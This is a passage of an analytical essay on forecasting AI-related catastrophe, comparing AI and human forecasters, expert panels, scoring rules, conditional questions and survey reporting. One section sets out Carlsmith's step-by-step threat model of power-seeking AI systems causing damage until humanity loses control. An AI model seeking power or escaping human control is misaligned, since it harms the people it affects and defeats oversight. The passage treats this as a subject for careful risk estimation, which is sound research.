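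The trend rule has also had successes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best language models trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points and had improved by 0.015 in about a year. Extending that trend predicted parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute judged that AI systems had probably reached parity by July.

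None of this helps much with catastrophe. No technology has killed a tenth of humanity within five years, so the no-change rule gives a risk of about zero. Extending a trend in test scores may suggest when AI will be very capable, but not whether it will kill anyone. To use past technologies, an analyst could apply Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has happened s times in n cases as

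(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no catastrophes in 20 major technologies, the estimate is 1/22, or 4.5%. With none in 100, it is about 1%. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether the list includes technologies like the steam engine and the printing press or only those that could plausibly kill millions, which is a matter of judgment.

A survey should therefore publish several simple forecasts beside the panel's. The no-change rule has done badly on AI benchmarks but well on economic growth and employment, where AI has had no large effect so far. Simple rules are not easy to beat, since individual XPT forecasters did no better than either assuming no change or extending the trend.

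### How good AI forecasters are

ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Researchers generate half from data series such as share prices and take the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

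The institute acknowledges an obvious weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the two sides answered different questions and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but it makes a fair objection in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams.

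A less obvious problem is that forecasters see the market's price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates what someone would score by repeating that price. On the benchmark's index, a person who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
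| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Other people had singled out these two beforehand, so testing them separately is reasonable, and in those tests both beat the price (p = 0.004 and 0.017).

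For AI risk, the top row of the table is the worrying one, because there is no well-informed market price for the risk of catastrophe in 2050. Without a market price to use, fairly basic AI models were barely better than answering 50% every time. The best systems search the web and would surely do better, but nobody has published how much better.

Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened, so a lead of 0.26 is like giving 70.2% to the right answer when the other team gives 70%. The p-value was 0.935, so this was effectively a tie. A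 year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points per question, which is like giving 70% to the right answer when the other team gives 57%.

The best individual professionals still scored slightly higher than the best individual bots. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, though professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, has changed position on whether AI systems can compete. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) attributes much of their success to speed, since an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. Speed helps when the answer depends on finding and counting things, but probably helps less when there is little to find.

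### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI systems' forecasts of catastrophe in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*. AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. At the launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week each model searches the web and gives its probabilities, with a short explanation and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

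The table compares the launch forecasts, from September 10, with what LEAP's experts had answered to a similar question in May and June.

| AI-related catastrophe | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

AIRO's and the experts' forecasts are roughly the same for 2030 but differ by a factor of three for 2050. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, AIRO's forecast was 8.5% and the experts' was 4.2%. Subtracting the AI-related part leaves 2.5% and 2.2%. Subtracting medians is only approximate, but the AI models' and experts' forecasts seem similar for pandemics, nuclear war and other non-AI causes, and different for AI.

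The models' forecasts for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above Opus 5's.

AIRO's forecasts come from good short-term forecasters, which is a reason to take them seriously. But neither AI systems nor the experts have a record on questions that take 25 years to settle.

AI systems did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago, and they seemed to partly misunderstand the task (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Researchers there expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. AIRO also asks conditional questions. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor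 of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Until the new test is finished, the direction of that change deserves more trust than its size.

Policymakers often want to know whether a policy would reduce the risk, which is harder still to answer. Governments may adopt strict rules because AI already looks dangerous, so a high risk under strict rules wouldn't show that the rules do harm. The institute is studying such questions with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see what happens.

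AI forecasters, like the panel, have underestimated AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance in the early summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In November, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of one, the Riemann hypothesis. Replacing the experts with AI models would not have corrected their underestimate on this question.

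The four models' forecasts are also not independent. The models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and were probably trained on much of the same text, including published forecasts by LEAP and the XPT. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, a figure chosen for illustration, averaging all four would leave 85% of a single model's error variance. Adding more models may not help. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points worse than the professionals, while the team of ten matched them.

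Finally, these are AI systems judging the danger of AI. Their developers have a commercial stake in how dangerous AI seems and train the models in how to talk about it. As with a company's employees, nobody knows whether this pushes the estimates up or down. Comparing models from many developers, including open models that outsiders have retrained, would give some idea of how much the estimates depend on who built the model.

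Replacing a model can also move AIRO's figure when nothing has happened in the world. The median for 2050 would be between 6% and 7.5% if Opus 5 dropped out, and between 4.5% and 6% if GPT-6 Astra did. The institute could deal with this by running the old and new sets of models side by side for several weeks and publishing both figures.

### Showing experts the benchmark

Experts might forecast better if they knew what a trend line or an AI system predicts, but they might also just copy the prediction. If LEAP had shown its panel AIRO's 6% before asking about 2050, and the median had been 5%, no one could tell whether the experts had reached a similar forecast on their own or anchored on the 6%. ForecastBench has the same problem with market prices.

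The experts should therefore answer privately first. They can see past data before they answer, as they already do in LEAP, because old scores provide evidence without supplying a conclusion. The doctors who matched the scoring rules had often worked in a similar way, seeing the relevant facts but not the rule's result.

After that, the survey can show the simple rules and the AI forecast together, with the reasons for each, and invite a second answer. Seeing several benchmarks that disagree should make panelists less likely to anchor on any one of them. The organizers should collect the AI forecast on the day the panel answers, since a forecast made a month later may look better only because more had happened by then. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes expert, public and AI forecasts in one place and warns readers that their dates differ.

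Recording both answers lets researchers measure how far experts move toward the benchmark. Suppose an expert says 2%, sees a benchmark of 6%, and changes to 3%. The expert has moved a quarter of the way in percentage points and about 36% of the way in log-odds, which suit small risks better. Some people change their second answer whatever they see, so part of the panel should answer twice without seeing a benchmark, as a comparison group.

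For questions that settle within a year or two, the organizers can then score the first answers, the benchmark and the second answers. If the second answers beat both others, the experts are adding information to the benchmark, and the survey should use their revised forecasts. If the benchmark alone does best, it could replace the panel on that type of question and free the experts' time for others. For catastrophes there will be no scores, and the first answers should stay the headline result because they are the only ones readers can compare with AIRO as a separate opinion.

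## Asking about catastrophes that cannot be scored in time

The medical record is least helpful for judging forecasts of an AI catastrophe, the AI risk that gets the most attention. Clinical trials recur, and about 40% to 50% of them succeed, so results soon begin to separate good forecasters from bad ones. An AI catastrophe would be a single event, and experts either give it a low probability or disagree about the probability by a factor of hundreds.

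### How little a non-event shows

In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Suppose that humanity survives. The superforecaster gave this outcome a probability of 0.9962 and the expert gave it 0.97, so it favors the lower forecast by only

0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.027

To reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower figure, we would need about 112 independent periods without an extinction, because 1.027ⁿ = 20 when n = ln 20 / ln 1.027 ≈ 112. The forecasts covered the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, so observing 112 such periods in sequence would take almost 9,000 years. An extinction would shift the odds by a factor of eight towards the higher figure, but almost no one would be alive to score the forecasts.

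Scoring forecasters before a rare catastrophe happens can also favor the less accurate ones. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a global pandemic each year. A pandemic arrives every 50 years on average, and until one does, people who say 2% have a worse record than people who say almost 0%.

The Brier score barely corrects this even when the pandemic comes. Over 50 years with one pandemic, the squared errors add up to 0.98 for someone who always says 2% and 1.00 for someone who always says 0%. The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to what happened, separates them much better. Over the same 50 years, the total penalty is 4.9 for always saying 2%, 9.2 for always saying 0.01%, and infinite for always saying 0%. The logarithmic score is therefore better for rare events, but no scoring rule helps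 until some of those events have happened.

### What experts say now

In their latest forecasts, made between May 19 and June 10, 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute defines such a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is over 800 million people at today's population.

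Another large panel seems far more worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 under business as usual. Each of those chances is over 30 times LEAP's figure for all AI risks together. Much of the gap must come from the word "catastrophic," which in the Delphi study could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion.

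The definition may not fully explain the disagreement between the panels, because LEAP also asked about a smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. AI risks overlap, so the Delphi experts' combined figure could be much lower than that, and they may have counted losses spread over many small incidents. Still, the panels appear to disagree about the next five years, and we can check their forecasts against what happens.

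### Bird flu forecasts

Scored forecasts of rare harms are scarce in medicine too. The 2020 vaccine survey's question about a boxed warning had no closing date.

A better example concerns the bird flu virus H5N1. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical experts and 17 experts from related fields at a meeting on pandemic influenza. The median medical expert gave a 15% chance that the virus would start spreading efficiently between people within three years. The experts from related fields gave a much higher chance.

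*Deliberating the scientific evidence base for influenza transmission to raw milk consumers* reports that H5N1 has still not caused a human pandemic, nearly three decades after doctors recorded the first human cases. The medical experts' forecast of 15% gets a Brier score of 0.02, close to a perfect 0. A forecast of 0% would have scored better, as it does for any event that doesn't happen.

The absence of a pandemic does not show that the medical experts were too worried. If the chance of one within three years really was 15%, there was an 85% chance that none would happen. Even if the same 15% had applied to ten three-year periods in a row, there would have been a 20% chance of no pandemic in any of them, so thirty years without one would be weak evidence against the forecast.

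A flu pandemic did begin in 2009, but a different virus, H1N1, caused it. If the survey had asked about any new strain of flu, the most alarmed respondents might have scored best. An AI survey that asks only about one danger, such as a virus designed with AI, could miss a related catastrophe in the same way, so it should also ask about the wider class of dangers.

The medical experts also thought there was almost no chance that adequate vaccines would be available if H5N1 spread. Nobody can score that forecast, because the condition was never met.

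### Forecasts that depend on nearer events

A survey can ask experts about something that will be known within a few years, and how the outcome would change their forecast of a catastrophe. LEAP did this with its scenarios for AI progress up to 2030.

| AI-related catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
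| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Readers will be able to see in 2030 which column applies, but they can already check whether the columns are consistent with each other. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the figures for 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. The figures for 2030 would imply 24% and those for 2100 would imply 38%. These are reasonably consistent, given that LEAP also has a middle scenario and medians need not combine exactly. But this check cannot detect an error that affects every forecast by the same factor, because dividing every number in the table by ten would leave the implied chances unchanged.

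Conditional questions can also show where people disagree. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's forecasts on AI risk with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports results from a survey after the tournament. The superforecasters who answered it had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the AI experts had put it at 2%. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, the two groups put the risk at 1% and 6%. The ratio between their estimates fell from about nine to six, so disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap.

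METR tried this with nearer-term conditions in a 2025 pilot survey. It asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

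The experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the consequences of faster progress. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%, and the disagreement remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. With 18 people, this result is only suggestive, but the adversarial collaboration on AI risk also found that learning the outcomes of nearer events would resolve little of the disagreement. Researchers can score forecasts of faster progress, but whether that progress would lead to disaster is still a matter of judgment.

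### Splitting the risk into steps

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The last two columns show the results if every probability is 10 percentage points lower or higher, up to a maximum of 100%.

| Step | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
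| People can build the relevant AI systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| The damage grows until humanity has lost control | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
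| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

The highest product is eight times the lowest, although few people would call a 10-point difference on any one of these steps a serious disagreement. The XPT's experts and superforecasters differed by the same ratio in their forecasts of extinction.

Errors compound less if they point in different directions. If each of the six steps is typically wrong by a factor of 1.25 and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.7. If all six err in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 1.25⁶, or about 3.8. Someone who is generally optimistic or pessimistic about AI will probably lean the same way at every step. Carlsmith calls the numbers "subjective, unstable" and would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the six steps.

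*Multiple Stage Fallacy* raises a more basic objection, that anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Its example is Nate Silver's early forecast that Donald Trump would not win the Republican nomination, which Silver made by multiplying Trump's chances at six stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people first thought, so the chances at the last two should be higher.

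The effect can be large. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages. There is a 10% chance that it is strong and passes each stage 90% of the time, and a 90% chance that it is weak and passes each stage 45% of the time. Its average chance of passing the first stage is 49.5%, and using that figure for all six stages gives 0.495⁶, or 1.5%. The correct answer is 0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶, or 6.1%. A survey that splits a risk into steps should therefore remind respondents at each step what has already happened, and should also ask for the overall probability separately. If someone's steps multiply to 1% but their direct answer is 10%, the organizers can show them both numbers and ask which they believe.

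A very small product also has to allow for the possibility that the whole argument is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make this point in *Probing the Improbable*, using safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. If A means that the argument is sound, then

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | A) × P(A) + P(catastrophe | not A) × P(not A)

The XPT's superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is flawed, and the risk would then be 0.1%, the total risk is about 0.0011%. That is eleven times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. The 0.1% is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the risk if their own argument is wrong.

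Detailed risk models with many steps need more estimates than experts have time to give. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses language models to simulate experts with different backgrounds and averages their answers. It checks, among other things, whether the estimates change sensibly when an attacker becomes more capable and how they compare with human experts' answers. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), some participants worried about the lack of empirical validation, but many wanted to explore the idea because human experts are scarce and expensive. Agreement with human experts helps show whether language models can replace them, but it doesn't validate the estimates, because nobody has scored the human experts on these questions either.

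### Rewarding people for predicting one another

People put more care into a forecast when someone will score it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts that have no outcome to check them against. Each forecaster earns more for coming closer to the median answer of a separate panel of people with good forecasting records. If everyone expects the other panel to try to be accurate, their best strategy is to try to be accurate too.

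The researchers tested the method on ten questions whose outcomes could be checked, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of June 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third was entered in a prize draw. The table gives the median error relative to the prize-draw group's average, in standard deviations. A more negative number means a smaller error.

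| Reward | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Prize draw | 433 | −0.34 |
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |

Rewarding people for matching the superforecasters worked almost exactly as well as rewarding accuracy. It did slightly worse on a second measure that used people's whole ranges (p = 0.03). But the superforecasters were accurate, with a median error of −0.87, and people could look up current values for most of these quantities. We don't know whether either is true for extinction risk.

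In a second test, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams never spoke to each other, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts of total deaths, however, were much too low. Their combined medians were 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, while the actual figures were almost 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021.

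The incentives can also fail, because if everyone expects everyone else to answer zero, answering zero wins the prize. Karger and colleagues reply that this won't happen if forecasters know that at least one of them is working conscientiously. In their anonymous follow-up survey, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their answers had sometimes differed from their beliefs, usually by a small amount.

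For its questions beyond 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which asked people for their own forecasts and for their predictions of other people's. Those who predicted others best gave lower estimates of risk. The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others best, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. For AI experts, the corresponding figures were 0.24% and 3%.

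The best forecasters' answers do not show that the lower figure is right, partly because the top fifth of experts was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and often discuss forecasts together. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts. Karger and colleagues found in the XPT that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, but someone can misjudge other people's forecasts and still be right about AI. Accuracy on the XPT's short-term questions also had no clear relationship with views on long-term risk.

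*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends scoring people on how well they predict a panel's answers, as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. A survey can reasonably use these scores to encourage effort, but it shouldn't give more weight to people who score well on them, since that would mostly pull the result towards what the panel already thinks.

### Odds and comparison risks

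Part of the difficulty is expressing very small numbers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%," and "10 in 200" as riskier than "1 in 20." Frequencies may be easier to use for risks below 1%, but communicators should avoid comparing "1 in x" figures with different values of x. A survey could therefore use one denominator throughout, so LEAP's 0.3% and 2% would become 3 in 1,000 and 20 in 1,000.

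Asking experts for frequencies doesn't work for every rare event. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that specialists in cancer of the esophagus, a rare disease in the Netherlands, found it very hard or impossible to imagine 100 patients with particular characteristics. Questions framed as lotteries also failed, because they described situations too rare or unethical to imagine. Experts on AI risk would surely find it no easier to picture 1,000 possible futures, three of which contain an AI catastrophe.

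Comparing AI with other dangers avoids some of this. The XPT's superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, and nuclear weapons 17 times as likely as natural causes other than disease. The philosopher Toby Ord, using a broader definition than extinction and a deadline of 2120, ranked the three risks in the same order, at 10%, 0.1% and 0.01%. But his figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear weapons.

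An agreed ranking can help a funder choose between causes, but it doesn't measure how large any of the risks is. A familiar comparison can also anchor people's answers, which may partly explain why the public's answers to the XPT's two question formats differed so much.

### Whether to use such numbers at all

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is "no scientific way to determine the odds" of AI wiping out humanity. On this view, a figure such as 2% misleads because it looks like a measurement. Sempere adds that forecasters may not have considered the right possibilities, since most observers did not foresee the rise of large language models. A published forecast can also change what happens. If a government acts on a high estimate and no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the estimate was wrong or the government prevented the catastrophe.

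The opposing view is that people who refuse to give a number still act as though the risk were above or below some level. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. A catastrophe kills 800 million people, and the government values each life at $1 million, so the loss is $800 trillion. Ignoring other costs and benefits, the measure is worth its price if

probability × 0.1 × $800 trillion > price

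At a price of $10 billion, the measure is justified only if the probability is above 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. A government that rejects it on these grounds is treating the risk as lower than that, even if no one states a number. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly examines how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth.

The example also shows when precision matters. XPT superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and AI experts put it at 12%. Either figure would justify spending $10 billion on the measure. At $5 trillion the threshold is 6.25%, so only the experts' figure would justify it. The disagreement hardly matters for some decisions, which may be why both groups gave AI the largest share when asked in the XPT to divide an extra $10,000 between dangers to humanity. But the assumption that the measure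 cuts the risk by a tenth is as hard to validate as the risk estimates.

Medicine has long ranked evidence, usually with systematic reviews of randomized trials at or near the top and expert opinion at the bottom. The oncologists who could barely tell successful treatments from unsuccessful ones show why. But doctors still turn to experts when they can't run a trial. Nobody could randomly assign countries to face a pandemic with or without quarantine, for example. *Non-pharmaceutical public health interventions for pandemic influenza* combined a review of published evidence with a January 2006 meeting of virologists, clinicians, lawyers, historians and others. The panel helped to identify measures worth considering, such as isolating patients and closing schools, which is a more modest task than putting a probability on each.

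The same ranking should apply to AI surveys. A panel's estimate of catastrophic risk is low-grade evidence, and a government can use it because nothing better exists. The government should give it less weight as soon as better evidence appears, such as measurements of how often AI systems cause smaller harms. It can reasonably use the estimate to decide whether a danger deserves attention, but not to defend a policy that would only make sense if the risk were 3% rather than 2%.

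### What to publish

A report on catastrophic risk should show the full spread of answers beside the median. If half of one panel's answers fall between 1% and 4% and half of another's fall between 0.001% and 40%, both panels can have a median of 2%, but only the first is close to agreement. The share of respondents who answered exactly zero is also worth reporting, because some of them may have rounded down.

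Survey organizers should publish the question's exact wording and response format next to the result, including the number of deaths, the deadline, any assumed conditions and any example risks. Readers cannot interpret the 272 experts' "more than 10%" or LEAP's 0.3% without their definitions. The organizers should give the response rate for the catastrophe question as well as for the whole survey, since people can skip a question they find silly or upsetting. They should also show separate results for people with a financial, professional or public stake in the answer, and state that nobody has scored the panel's forecasts of such events.

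A survey report should give the reasons behind high and low answers, because events can test a reason long before they test the probability. Some of LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe unlikely because smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules first. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If serious accidents happen and governments still impose no rules, the experts who relied on that reason should raise their estimates.
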